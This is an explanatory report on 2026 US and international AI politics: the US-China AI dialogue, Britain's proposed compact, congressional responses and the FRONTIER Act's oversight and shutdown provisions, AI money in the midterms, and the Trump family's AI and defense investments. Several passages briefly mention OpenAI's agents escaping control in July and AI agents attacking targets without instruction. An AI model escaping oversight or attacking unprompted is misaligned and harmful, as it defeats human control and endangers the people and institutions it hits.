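At the United Nations General Assembly on September 22, Trump rejected "globalist" control of AI and promised that the United States would keep racing to become the undisputed leader (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). The same day, Secretary-General António Guterres used his last address to the assembly to ask for guardrails. Trump's position continued existing policy, since Kratsios had told the UN Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected centralized global governance of AI.

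Nobody in the September dispute had proposed that the UN should control AI, though many Americans would share Trump's reluctance to let a world body decide what American companies can build. Amodei wanted agreements between governments, which each could refuse to sign and could leave if the other cheated. The United States made arms control treaties with the Soviet Union for decades while keeping control of its own missiles.

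Trump was already negotiating with China. He and Xi had agreed at their May summit to start talks between their governments on AI, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first talks took place during a round of trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

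Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. If a swarm of agents like the one in July attacked a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might at first take it for an American attack, and a quick message through the channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. But Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists nothing that would slow AI development.

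The two governments described the subject of the dialogue differently. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House had announced Xi's acceptance of the term. The American text therefore established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared this with the Chinese text, which called it an "AI Dialogue". The American name is also odd because superintelligence normally means AI far beyond human ability, and Trump thinks the fear of such AI is a hoax.

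As soon as Xi left, Trump played the agreement down, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

Before the next summit, Bessent nevertheless said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but warned against illusions about how much the two countries had in common. Neither side would lose its lead by sharing test methods. Sharing them might also make a later agreement easier, because inspectors need to agree on what they are measuring.

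Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, at the summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump told the other leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. This is much milder than calling every danger a hoax, but in the same speech he promised not to allow "anything to control and stifle SI". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted this with Xi's call for human control.

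The most concrete result came the next day, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed on the same principle for nuclear weapons only. The new agreement is broader, but "major" can be interpreted in many ways, and neither country can easily check whether a person in the other's military makes the decision or just approves what the AI recommends.

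The agreement also resembles one of the limits that the Pentagon punished Anthropic in February for keeping. The two aren't identical, since Anthropic's ban covered any weapon that picks and attacks its own targets, including small ones. Still, Trump accepted from Xi the kind of restriction that his administration wouldn't accept from an American supplier. It's reasonable for presidents rather than companies to make such rules, but Trump can't easily maintain that every limit on AI helps China after agreeing to one himself.

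Bessent said that competition between the two countries had "nothing to do with" the military agreement. That was a concession that rivals can agree on a limit when both are better off with it. Amodei had proposed such a limit on the speed of AI development, but it would be much harder to negotiate because it would affect who wins the competition. Trump and Xi were due to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Miami.

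### Britain's Manchester Compact

The British government wants more countries to join an agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that the world might be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. His office published the proposal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

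The United States and China both belong to the G20, and in their talks with each other they have already accepted weak versions of some of the compact's terms. Independent checks would go further than anything Trump and Xi have announced. They would also be the most useful part of the compact, since each country is racing mainly because it can't tell what the other is doing. But the G20 works by consensus and can't force its members to do anything, so Trump or Xi could reduce the compact to a statement of good intentions.

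Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Waiting makes some sense because rules shared by many countries would put British companies at less of a disadvantage. But Trump gives the same reason for having no American rules. Britain also has less to lose than the United States by regulating first, because it has no company competing to lead the field.

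## How Republicans and Democrats responded

Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to pass a law over a president's veto, so Trump can block any AI bill as long as most Republicans stay with him. Quite a few Republicans didn't share his view that the danger is a hoax, but most of those who disagreed with him wanted to move slowly or let the industry act first. Democrats were more alarmed but disagreed among themselves about whether a federal law should replace existing state rules.

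### Republicans

On the morning of Trump's posts, Vice President JD Vance told reporters, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything," Boak reported. Vance also acknowledged that AI has risks and wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules, though he suspected that the companies' request was a "Trojan horse". His call for calm was consistent with believing in the risks, but his support for rules contradicted Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax.

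House Speaker Mike Johnson's main argument against rushing to regulate AI was competition with China. On CNN on September 13, he warned that if Congress did so in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). A day later he conceded that "we may need to do something", though he thought guardrails already existed, Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*. By Tuesday he was recommending that AI companies regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted him: "If they want to slow it down, they should." He called the industry's warnings about human extinction overstated and rejected a moratorium, which Amodei had also ruled out.

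Johnson told reporters that Congress is "not the expert on this subject" because its members aren't inside the AI companies, and he had said on a podcast that he had never used a chatbot. He deserves some credit for admitting this, but Congress's lack of expertise is a better argument for hiring experts than for leaving the companies alone. Few members of Congress could design an airliner, but Congress created an agency that employs people who understand airliner design.

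David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made a similar case more sharply. He told the companies to go ahead and slow down, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also thought they had a selfish motive, because they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the warnings less credible, since a company that expects to pay for a disaster has reason to think it could happen.

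The approach Johnson and Sacks favored also leaves companies that slow down together open to antitrust suits, like the one subscribers filed later that week.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune saw a larger role for Congress. "Guardrails there make sense to me," he said of the most advanced models, and thought AI might carry "consequential risks". But he wanted a light touch and complained that some people always talk about the worst case. Thune had worked on AI legislation for years and once chaired the committee responsible for it. His view mattered more than most senators' because he largely controlled which bills reached the Senate floor.

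Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to the word "hoax". He proposed a remedy fairly close to Johnson's, in which the industry would start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out how to regulate itself, and Congress could then write some of the results into law. Tillis was retiring and had little to fear from Trump, but more than a dozen Republican lawmakers also told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Saying this to a reporter is easy and commits nobody to a particular bill, but it was unusual for so many Republicans to differ publicly with Trump on something he had just called a hoax.

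Josh Hawley of Missouri was probably the Republican who disagreed most with Trump. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that, at a hearing he chaired on September 30, Hawley called for new AI regulations and promoted a forthcoming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. If Sacks is right that companies already face enormous liability, the bill would change less than Hawley hopes. But courts have had little chance to decide who is liable when an agent attacks a stranger without being told to, and a statute would settle that before the first big case. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026) cited Politico's view that Hawley's populist campaign was exposing a split in the party.

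Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reports that other Republicans dismissed the companies' warnings as an attempt to make money. Hawley doesn't trust the companies either, and he had refused to consider the antitrust waiver that Amodei wanted. These Republicans agree that AI companies are greedy but draw opposite conclusions. Someone who thinks a greedy company would invent a danger will ignore its warnings, while someone who thinks it would endanger the public will want to regulate it. A company could do both, so a low opinion of Anthropic doesn't settle whether Congress should act.

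Some of Trump's supporters outside Congress were also uneasy. His former adviser Steve Bannon took part in a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington on September 15, the day after the posts. Senator Bernie Sanders, who disagrees with Bannon on most issues, also took part.

### Democrats

Rahm Emanuel, the former Chicago mayor and White House chief of staff, was among the first Democrats to respond, on September 12, before Trump had written anything. He read Amodei's essay as an admission that the country was "driving down a dark, winding road on wet pavement with the headlights off" and accused Trump of having nodded off, a good campaign line that contained no policy.

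Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, called for Congress to "slow down the pace of development" to avoid a possible catastrophe. This was close to what Amodei had asked for. Kight and colleagues found that most of the alarm in Congress came from Democrats. But Democrats were in the minority in both chambers that September, so they could call for a slowdown without having to draft the legislation for it.

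Some Democrats thought the industry already had too much say. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and asked her colleagues to stop "saying the industry can do what it wants". She wanted federal standards with independent testing. Voluntary evaluators like those Anthropic and OpenAI had promised wouldn't meet that demand. Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, which went well beyond what the companies wanted.

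Democrats also disagreed about preemption. Jeffries pointed to a bill by Lori Trahan of Massachusetts as an example of his party's work on AI. But the bill would override some state laws, so some Democrats and some AI safety advocates disliked it. Cantwell opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan wrote that bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June they released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, 2026). On July 23 they introduced its section on catastrophic risks separately as the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It was the most comprehensive AI safety bill then before Congress, and it had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, which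 OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI system without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The bill doesn't cover job losses, biased decisions or electricity costs.

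A company's duties depend on its size. Each row below adds to the duties in the row before it, and the dollar amounts cover the previous three years.

| Who is covered | What they must do |
|---|---|
| Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model it releases, including its tests for catastrophic risk; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
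| Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish a safety framework and follow it; pay for an independent audit every year; report every three months on the risks of models used inside the company |
| Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether the safety measures are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

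The audit and the licensed review check different things. If a company's framework promises one day of testing before each release and the company does that testing, the auditor would find that it had kept its promise, but the licensed reviewer could conclude that one day is far too short. The reviewer has to send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't ask for a more favorable draft before the government sees the report.

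A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and license the reviewers. The U.S. attorney general, and state attorneys general who signed up to receive the reports, could sue companies for up to $1 million a day for each violation. Trahan preferred having this work at Commerce, "out in the open where the public can see it", to having it inside the national security agencies, which Trump's June order had put in charge of choosing the models to examine.

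The thresholds have two weaknesses. First, a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so one that spent $5 billion developing a very capable model and sold almost nothing would be exempt from the audits. Second, the under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training methods improve, companies will be able to build dangerous models with fewer calculations, and the bill would gradually cover a smaller share of those models unless Congress amended it.

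#### The power to stop a model

Under section 8, the secretary of commerce could order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

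This would fill most of the gaps in existing law. A company couldn't avoid the order by selling only to Americans or by publishing the weights, as it might avoid export rules. The secretary could also stop an internal test, which no official clearly has the power to do now. The order might not have covered OpenAI's July test, because the secretary would have had to foresee an injury or loss far larger than the attack caused.

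The bill would also limit presidents. It makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An export letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if officials sent it for that reason, although they could try giving another reason, such as foreign spying. Trump would have to act through his commerce secretary and explain the decision in writing. But he would keep a good deal of influence, because he could still choose the secretary and dismiss one who disagreed with him.

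The February measures against Anthropic suggest a reason to worry about the provisional orders. A company could ask the department for a hearing, but courts generally couldn't block a provisional order before the secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that section 8 or the secretary's powers are unconstitutional. A company that claimed the secretary was punishing it for criticizing the president would be challenging one order, not the law itself, so it might have to wait for the final order. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic on a claim like that. Congress probably should fix this, and could do so with one sentence.

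Anthropic's leaked October bill would instead make officials go to court first. That protects companies better from a vindictive official but protects the public less from a model that is already dangerous. An emergency order that a judge must review within a few days might be a reasonable compromise.

#### State laws and timing

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. Much of California's law on the largest developers covers these areas. California could argue from the word "new" that its existing law would survive, but the bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws such as fraud laws.

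The preemption in the bill as introduced has no end date. The June draft limited it to three years, and Roll Call described it that way in September. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticized the removal of the limit and pointed out that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for licensed reviewers would take years to set up.

The timetable in the bill supports ARI's complaint. If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, the department would have had until January 2027 to write the licensing rules. The largest companies would not have had to hire a reviewer until a year after the first reviewer with room for clients got its license. That would probably not have been before 2028, after the period in Amodei's forecast. The emergency power would have started at once, but officials would have had little of the information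 they needed to use it well.

Defenders of preemption also reasonably argue that fifty different sets of rules could cost companies a lot without making anyone much safer. Republicans are unlikely to support a bill that leaves all those rules in place. The obvious compromise is to let state laws stand until the federal reviews begin.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. It had not become law by early December. The bill will die if this Congress doesn't pass it before January 3, 2027, when the term ends, though its sponsors can introduce it again.

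### Other bills

Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal had a narrower bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley tactfully described it as a way to put "a little more process" around the administration's existing informal testing. He and Blumenthal were blunter in a letter to congressional leaders, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that they were asking for a vote.

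Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time, which OpenAI did not do in July, and if the model is still on computers the company controls.

Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, on a bill that would require frontier AI companies to guard against catastrophic risks and accept federal oversight. They hadn't released the text by mid-September. Thune was the most powerful supporter of any of these bills, but even he wasn't sure this one would "get any traction".

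### What they said and how they voted

Politicians had many chances to take a position on these bills but almost no chance to vote on them. Johnson signaled that the House would leave for six weeks, until after the election, without acting on AI safety. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that AI regulation wasn't discussed in depth at their party's policy lunch on September 15. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially no chance left to act before the midterms. Two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill in time.

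Nobody knows how many of the dozen or more concerned Republicans would vote for a law that Trump opposed. The best earlier evidence is from July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Only Tillis, who later objected to Trump's use of "hoax", voted to keep it. Cruz had championed the moratorium but voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Both votes would have been hard to predict from what the two senators said about AI, and the 99 to 1 total may understate how much senators disagreed.

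Congress was more willing to address electricity costs. In late September, the only measure it could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on what data centers cost consumers, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Republicans had a strong reason to support it because they were defending data centers to voters who blamed the centers for higher bills.

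On December 1, after the election, the House passed a bill to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Patteson (2026), in *House passes landmark bill to slash red tape on energy and infrastructure*, reported that it split the Democrats and that many environmental groups thought it weakened basic protections. Campaigners who called it a "dirty data center deal" recorded each member's vote in No Dirty Data Center Deal's *BAAJA House Tracker*. The bill covers far more than data centers, and a Democrat could support it for wind farms or power lines, but some Democrats voted to make large projects easier to build soon after their party had campaigned against data centers.

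### AI in the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over data centers helped shape important races, while *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. Both can be right, because an issue that matters to a few thousand people can decide a close district without being the main topic anywhere else. The effect of anger over data centers is hard to separate from other reasons to vote against the president's party, such as expensive gasoline.

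Data centers divided the parties more clearly than AI in general. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (a skeptic) to 5 (a booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, while the results on AI as a whole were mixed (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). The NBC poll suggests that Republican voters were much less enthusiastic than their representatives.

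The AI industry spent heavily to protect its allies, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The best known, Leading the Future, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side of the argument about regulation, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to the political arm of Public First, which supports AI safeguards. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, helps run Public First.

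By late October, groups favorable to AI had spent over $29 million directly on candidates, about $18.5 million of it on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. This excludes spending by nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, so the real total was probably higher. Darline Graham, a Republican, had received $4.5 million, more than three times as much as any other candidate, and had been nicknamed "Data Center Darline". Groups skeptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

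*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI industry's super PACs had changed tactics by October because of a backlash from both parties. Their biggest general-election bet then lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which would be expected to welcome the losses, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

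A larger figure, $250 million, also circulated after the election, but it combines AI and cryptocurrency companies. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

These losses don't prove that AI money hurt the candidates who took it. The AI groups gave most of their money to Republicans, and Republicans in close races were likely to lose in a year when Democrats took both chambers. Some of the groups may also have spent the most on candidates who were already in trouble. To measure the money's effect, someone would have to compare these candidates with similar Republicans who got none. The results do show that tens of millions of dollars weren't enough to protect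 the industry's allies in a bad year.

Investors thought the election mattered for AI. Technology shares lost about $2.5 trillion in the following days, Smith reported, far more than they lost on the day of Trump's posts.

From January, Democrats will decide which AI bills get a vote. Lieu had already asked the party's leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will therefore need many Republican votes to pass an AI law over Trump's objections, and Tillis will have left the Senate by then, though Hawley will remain.

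## Business interests of Trump's family and allies in AI and defense

On September 16, two days after Trump's posts, former labor secretary Robert Reich attributed Trump's enthusiasm for AI to financial interests in an essay that ran in Truthdig as *Why Does Trump Love AI?* (2026). His first example, an investment by Trump's two eldest sons in American Data Centers, was out of date because the company had become a bitcoin miner, American Bitcoin, in 2025. But the family does have a lot of money in AI and defense technology, and some of those investments would benefit from the policy Trump was defending.

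A **conflict of interest** is a private interest that could influence an official's public decisions, whether or not it does. Suppose a school principal has to hire a bus company and her brother owns one of the bidders. She has a conflict as soon as the bids arrive, even if she picks someone else or her brother's buses are the best. It would be corruption if she took a share of his profits in exchange for the contract, or misused her job by showing him the other bids. Ownership records are enough to establish a conflict, but proving corruption usually requires evidence of what people said to each other or intended.

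### What the law covers

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute, section 208 of the criminal code, makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part in a decision that would directly affect their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child, or certain business partners and employers. The statute doesn't cover the president. *Trumpworld's presidential gold rush* (Axios, 2026) notes that federal conflict laws mostly leave the president out, partly because a president can't easily hand a decision to someone else. Trump can therefore legally set AI policy while owning shares in AI companies.

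Donald Trump Jr. and Eric Trump are private citizens and may invest in companies that sell to the government. Strictly speaking, their father and the officials who work for him have the conflict of interest, because they make public decisions and the sons don't.

Trump has to report his own stock trades, usually within 45 days, but only in broad ranges of value. His adult sons don't have to report theirs, so outsiders often know that the sons own part of a company but not how much.

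The Constitution has two clauses on emoluments, an old word for payments or profits that come with an office. One bars federal officeholders from accepting them from foreign governments without Congress's consent. The other bars the president from receiving anything beyond his salary from the federal government or the states. Neither clause mentions a president's children, and lawyers disagree about whether ordinary business profits count. Several lawsuits raised that question in Trump's first term, but in January 2021 the Supreme Court ordered lower courts to dismiss two of them because he had left office.

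Bribery law covers corruption, but prosecutors have to prove that an official agreed to trade an official act for something of value. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court also gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

### Trump's own shares

Earlier presidents often used a blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what they are. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's finding that Trump hasn't done this and has continued to buy and sell stocks in office. Good Morning America reported that a White House spokeswoman called his arrangement a blind trust "managed by his children", but a trust managed by the owner's children isn't blind in the usual sense.

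Replying to a post by Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Trump family wrote that large financial institutions held the family's assets in "broad market indexes" and that it was false to suggest the family was picking individual stocks. Fortune (2026) compared this claim with a filing that the federal ethics office released on May 14. The filing lists 3,642 individual trades in the first three months of 2026, worth at least $220 million in total. By September, the number of trades since Trump's return to office had reached about 30,000, according to Herald Economy's *AI 속도조절은 ‘안돼’라더니…트럼프 父子, 반도체·데이터센터에 거액 베팅* (2026), a Korean summary of the Post's reporting.

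The Trump Organization told Axios that neither Trump nor his family selects investments or hears about trades in advance. The number of trades supports part of that defense. His account made roughly 60 trades a day over the approximately 61 trading days in those three months, which looks much more like a professional manager's software than Trump choosing stocks himself.

An outside manager stops Trump from timing the trades, but he can still learn from his filings what he owns and know which policies would raise its price. The holdings have included Dell, the memory chip maker Micron and the power equipment maker GE Vernova. His account also bought shares in Broadcom, Texas Instruments, Credo and Super Micro Computer after calls for slower AI had pushed their prices down, Herald Economy reported. Democracy Defenders Fund's November report *The Family Legacy* (2026) lists the Nvidia shares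 in his trust separately.

Lighter AI regulation would help these shares more directly than almost anything else the family owns, because sales of chips and servers depend on how many data centers companies build. But the amounts are probably small relative to Trump's wealth. If his trust held $5 million of Nvidia stock, the 3.4 percent fall on the day of his posts would have cost him $170,000. Forbes had estimated his fortune at $7.3 billion a year earlier, according to The Daily Beast.

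The same outlet found trades in the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, one day after the Energy Department brought the company into a major program. The Daily Beast presented this as Trump cashing in. At 60 trades a day, some will fall close to a government announcement by chance. Only a comparison of all his trades with all the announcements would show whether he did better than chance.

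### Land for data centers

The family investment most exposed to the September dispute is in real estate. Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, an investment firm he joined days after his father's election in November 2024. The firm's assets have since grown from a few hundred million dollars to more than $3 billion. On August 13, 2026, a month before the posts, it announced a $1.2 billion fund for building projects in Florida, Texas and other southern states.

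The fund is only partly aimed at data centers, though Herald Economy described them as its target. *1789 Capital Closes $1.2 Billion Sun Belt Real Estate Development Fund* (2026), by the investment news site HedgeCo.Net, lists housing and manufacturing as well as "powered land" (sites with enough electricity for a data center). It also cites reports that Trump Jr. would sit on the committee that chooses the fund's investments. He doesn't have that role in the firm's defense investments.

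Powered land loses much of its value if a county bans data centers or if AI companies stop needing so many. In his posts, Trump attacked the critics of "AI and Data Centers", both of which this part of the fund depends on. Trump Jr. made a gentler version of his father's argument at a conference on November 17, after voters had approved dozens of local moratoriums. He said that "a lot of" the opposition to AI "is manufactured", but also that "that doesn't mean it's not real", according to Lotz (2026), in *Donald Trump Jr. signals investors underestimated AI pushback*. He attributed some of the opposition to poor messaging by the founders of the largest AI companies.

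Trump Media, which owns Truth Social, where the president defended AI, has a similar interest. It merged with TAE Technologies, a nuclear energy developer, and a slowdown in AI could reduce the demand for electricity that TAE hopes to meet.

### The loan to Vulcan Elements

The most troubling defense deal, which has very little to do with AI regulation, involves Vulcan Elements, a North Carolina company that makes rare-earth magnets used in missiles, drones and many ordinary products. In August 2025 Vulcan announced $65 million in new investment, some of it from 1789 Capital. In November, when Vulcan had fewer than 50 employees, the Pentagon announced plans to lend it $620 million, the largest loan in the history of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital.

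ProPublica's Robert Faturechi reported in May 2026 that the request for the loan came from Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and a close friend of Trump Jr. Faturechi relied on Defense Department records and on officials who spoke anonymously. One official said dozens of companies were under consideration, but Vulcan's deal was the only one that a top presidential aide had started. Such reviews normally take many months, but the staff finished this one in weeks.

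Estimates of Vulcan's value rose from about $200 million when 1789 Capital invested to about $2 billion after the announcement. Neither company has disclosed the size of 1789 Capital's stake. A 2 percent stake, for example, would have risen from $4 million to $40 million on paper.

Those involved denied favoritism. Trump Jr.'s spokesperson said Trump Jr. never spoke to Navarro about Vulcan and had "no knowledge about how this deal came together". 1789 Capital said it learned of the loan when the public did. The White House said Navarro and the Pentagon were working to secure the country's supply of critical minerals, and the Pentagon said outside connections play no part in its funding decisions. Vulcan's founder had earlier told reporters that the company got no political favors and, according to House Oversight Democrats (2026), had told congressional staff the same.

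There was a good public reason to lend to a company like Vulcan. China dominates the processing of rare earths and had recently restricted some exports, Navarro had often talked about the problem, and Vulcan had already won small defense contracts under Joe Biden. None of this explains why Navarro singled out Vulcan, though he might have an innocent reason that he hasn't given. He didn't answer ProPublica's questions.

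On August 4, four Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate this loan and other awards. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), they suggest that Navarro may have broken an ethics rule about matters involving people with whom an official seeks a financial relationship. That rule does not clearly cover friendship. A rule against using public office for the private gain of friends fits better, but an investigator would need to show that Navarro meant to benefit Trump Jr. The lawmakers also misdate the loan to August 2025, the month 1789 Capital invested, which makes the loan and the investment look closer together than they were.

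Vulcan would sell the same magnets whether Congress passed a strict AI law or none at all.

### Drones

Trump Jr. sits on the advisory board of Unusual Machines, a Florida maker of drone parts, and owns millions of dollars' worth of its shares. In September 2025 the company received a $12.8 million contract for drone components. By May 2026 it was under review for a Pentagon loan, and its share price rose by half on reports that the administration was discussing funding for drone makers. Trump Jr.'s spokesperson has said he doesn't "interface with the Federal Government" for any company he invests in or advises.

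Unusual Machines told investors in a presentation that it planned to make motors in Orlando, partly to avoid tariffs on Chinese drone technology (The Intercept, 2025). So the president affects the company's value through tariffs and defense spending.

Both brothers also invested in Powerus, a new drone company. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Sons Invested Millions In Drone Firm*, Powerus agreed on March 9, 2026, to merge with a golf-course operator in which the brothers already held stakes through American Ventures, an investment business. American Ventures' parent company, Dominari Holdings, is based in Trump Tower. Powerus wanted part of a $1.1 billion Pentagon program to build up American production of armed drones after the administration banned imports from China.

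In the Associated Press story *Drone Maker Partly Owned by Trump Sons Bids for Pentagon Contracts*, Powerus co-founder Brett Velicovich said there was "no conflict there". Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the arrangement corruption in the same story and expected officials to feel pressure to enrich the president's family. Velicovich is wrong by the ordinary definition of a conflict of interest, because an official choosing among bidders would know that the president's sons own part of one. But a bid is not enough to show corruption. In May, House Oversight Democrats (2026) complained about a drone company that won its first Pentagon contract weeks after both sons invested. The description fits Powerus, but the timing alone doesn't show how the Pentagon chose it.

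*Trump sons to Gulf states* (Condon, 2026) reported that Powerus has also offered its drone interceptors to Gulf states that depend on the US military for protection. A Gulf government might buy them to please Trump even if nobody asked it to. The foreign emoluments clause probably wouldn't apply, because the money would go to his sons' company.

Eric Trump has a separate investment in Xtend, an Israeli drone maker, according to Good Morning America's *Trump sons investing in domestic drone production businesses* (2026). The lawmakers' August letter lists no Pentagon award to Xtend. The Republic reported that Eric Trump, asked about possible conflicts in his drone investments, said he was "incredibly proud to invest in companies I believe in".

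The bills before Congress in September were about the most capable general-purpose models, so blocking them would do very little for drone makers such as Powerus or Unusual Machines. Drone makers might care about limits on weapons that choose their own targets.

### The larger contractors

The Washington Post counted $3.2 billion in federal contracts, investments and loans to 15 companies backed by Trump's sons' firms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Lawmakers call for Pentagon probe of Trump family-backed companies* (2026). ABC News later counted more than $6 billion by including promised money.

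However, SpaceX and Anduril account for 97 percent of the direct funding in the Post's count, as Il Foglio's *The defence makes the Trumps rich* (2026) pointed out. That leaves about $100 million for the other 13 companies, so the count can't include most of Vulcan's loan. SpaceX and Anduril were major contractors long before 1789 Capital bought shares in them, and they would have won a lot of work without it. The smaller companies are more suspicious as a group. The Post found that they had received more than three times as many contracts and other awards as before Trump's second term. But the Pentagon was also spending more on small technology companies in general, and investors try to choose firms that are about to win contracts.

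Anduril makes autonomous weapons and other military equipment. 1789 Capital invested in Anduril in June 2025, when Anduril was raising $2.5 billion. On October 6, 2026, Trump announced a $6.6 billion project at a Baltimore County shipyard, where Anduril will make submarine parts. The Navy is paying $2.9 billion of that. ABC News' *Trump sons' investments have won billions in Pentagon contracts since his election* (2026) counted 135 other contracts since the investment, worth about $1.8 billion so far. Anduril didn't respond to ABC News' questions.

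A limit on autonomous weapons could hurt Anduril. Yet six weeks later Trump agreed with Xi Jinping that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military actions, which would be odd if he were trying to protect his son's investment.

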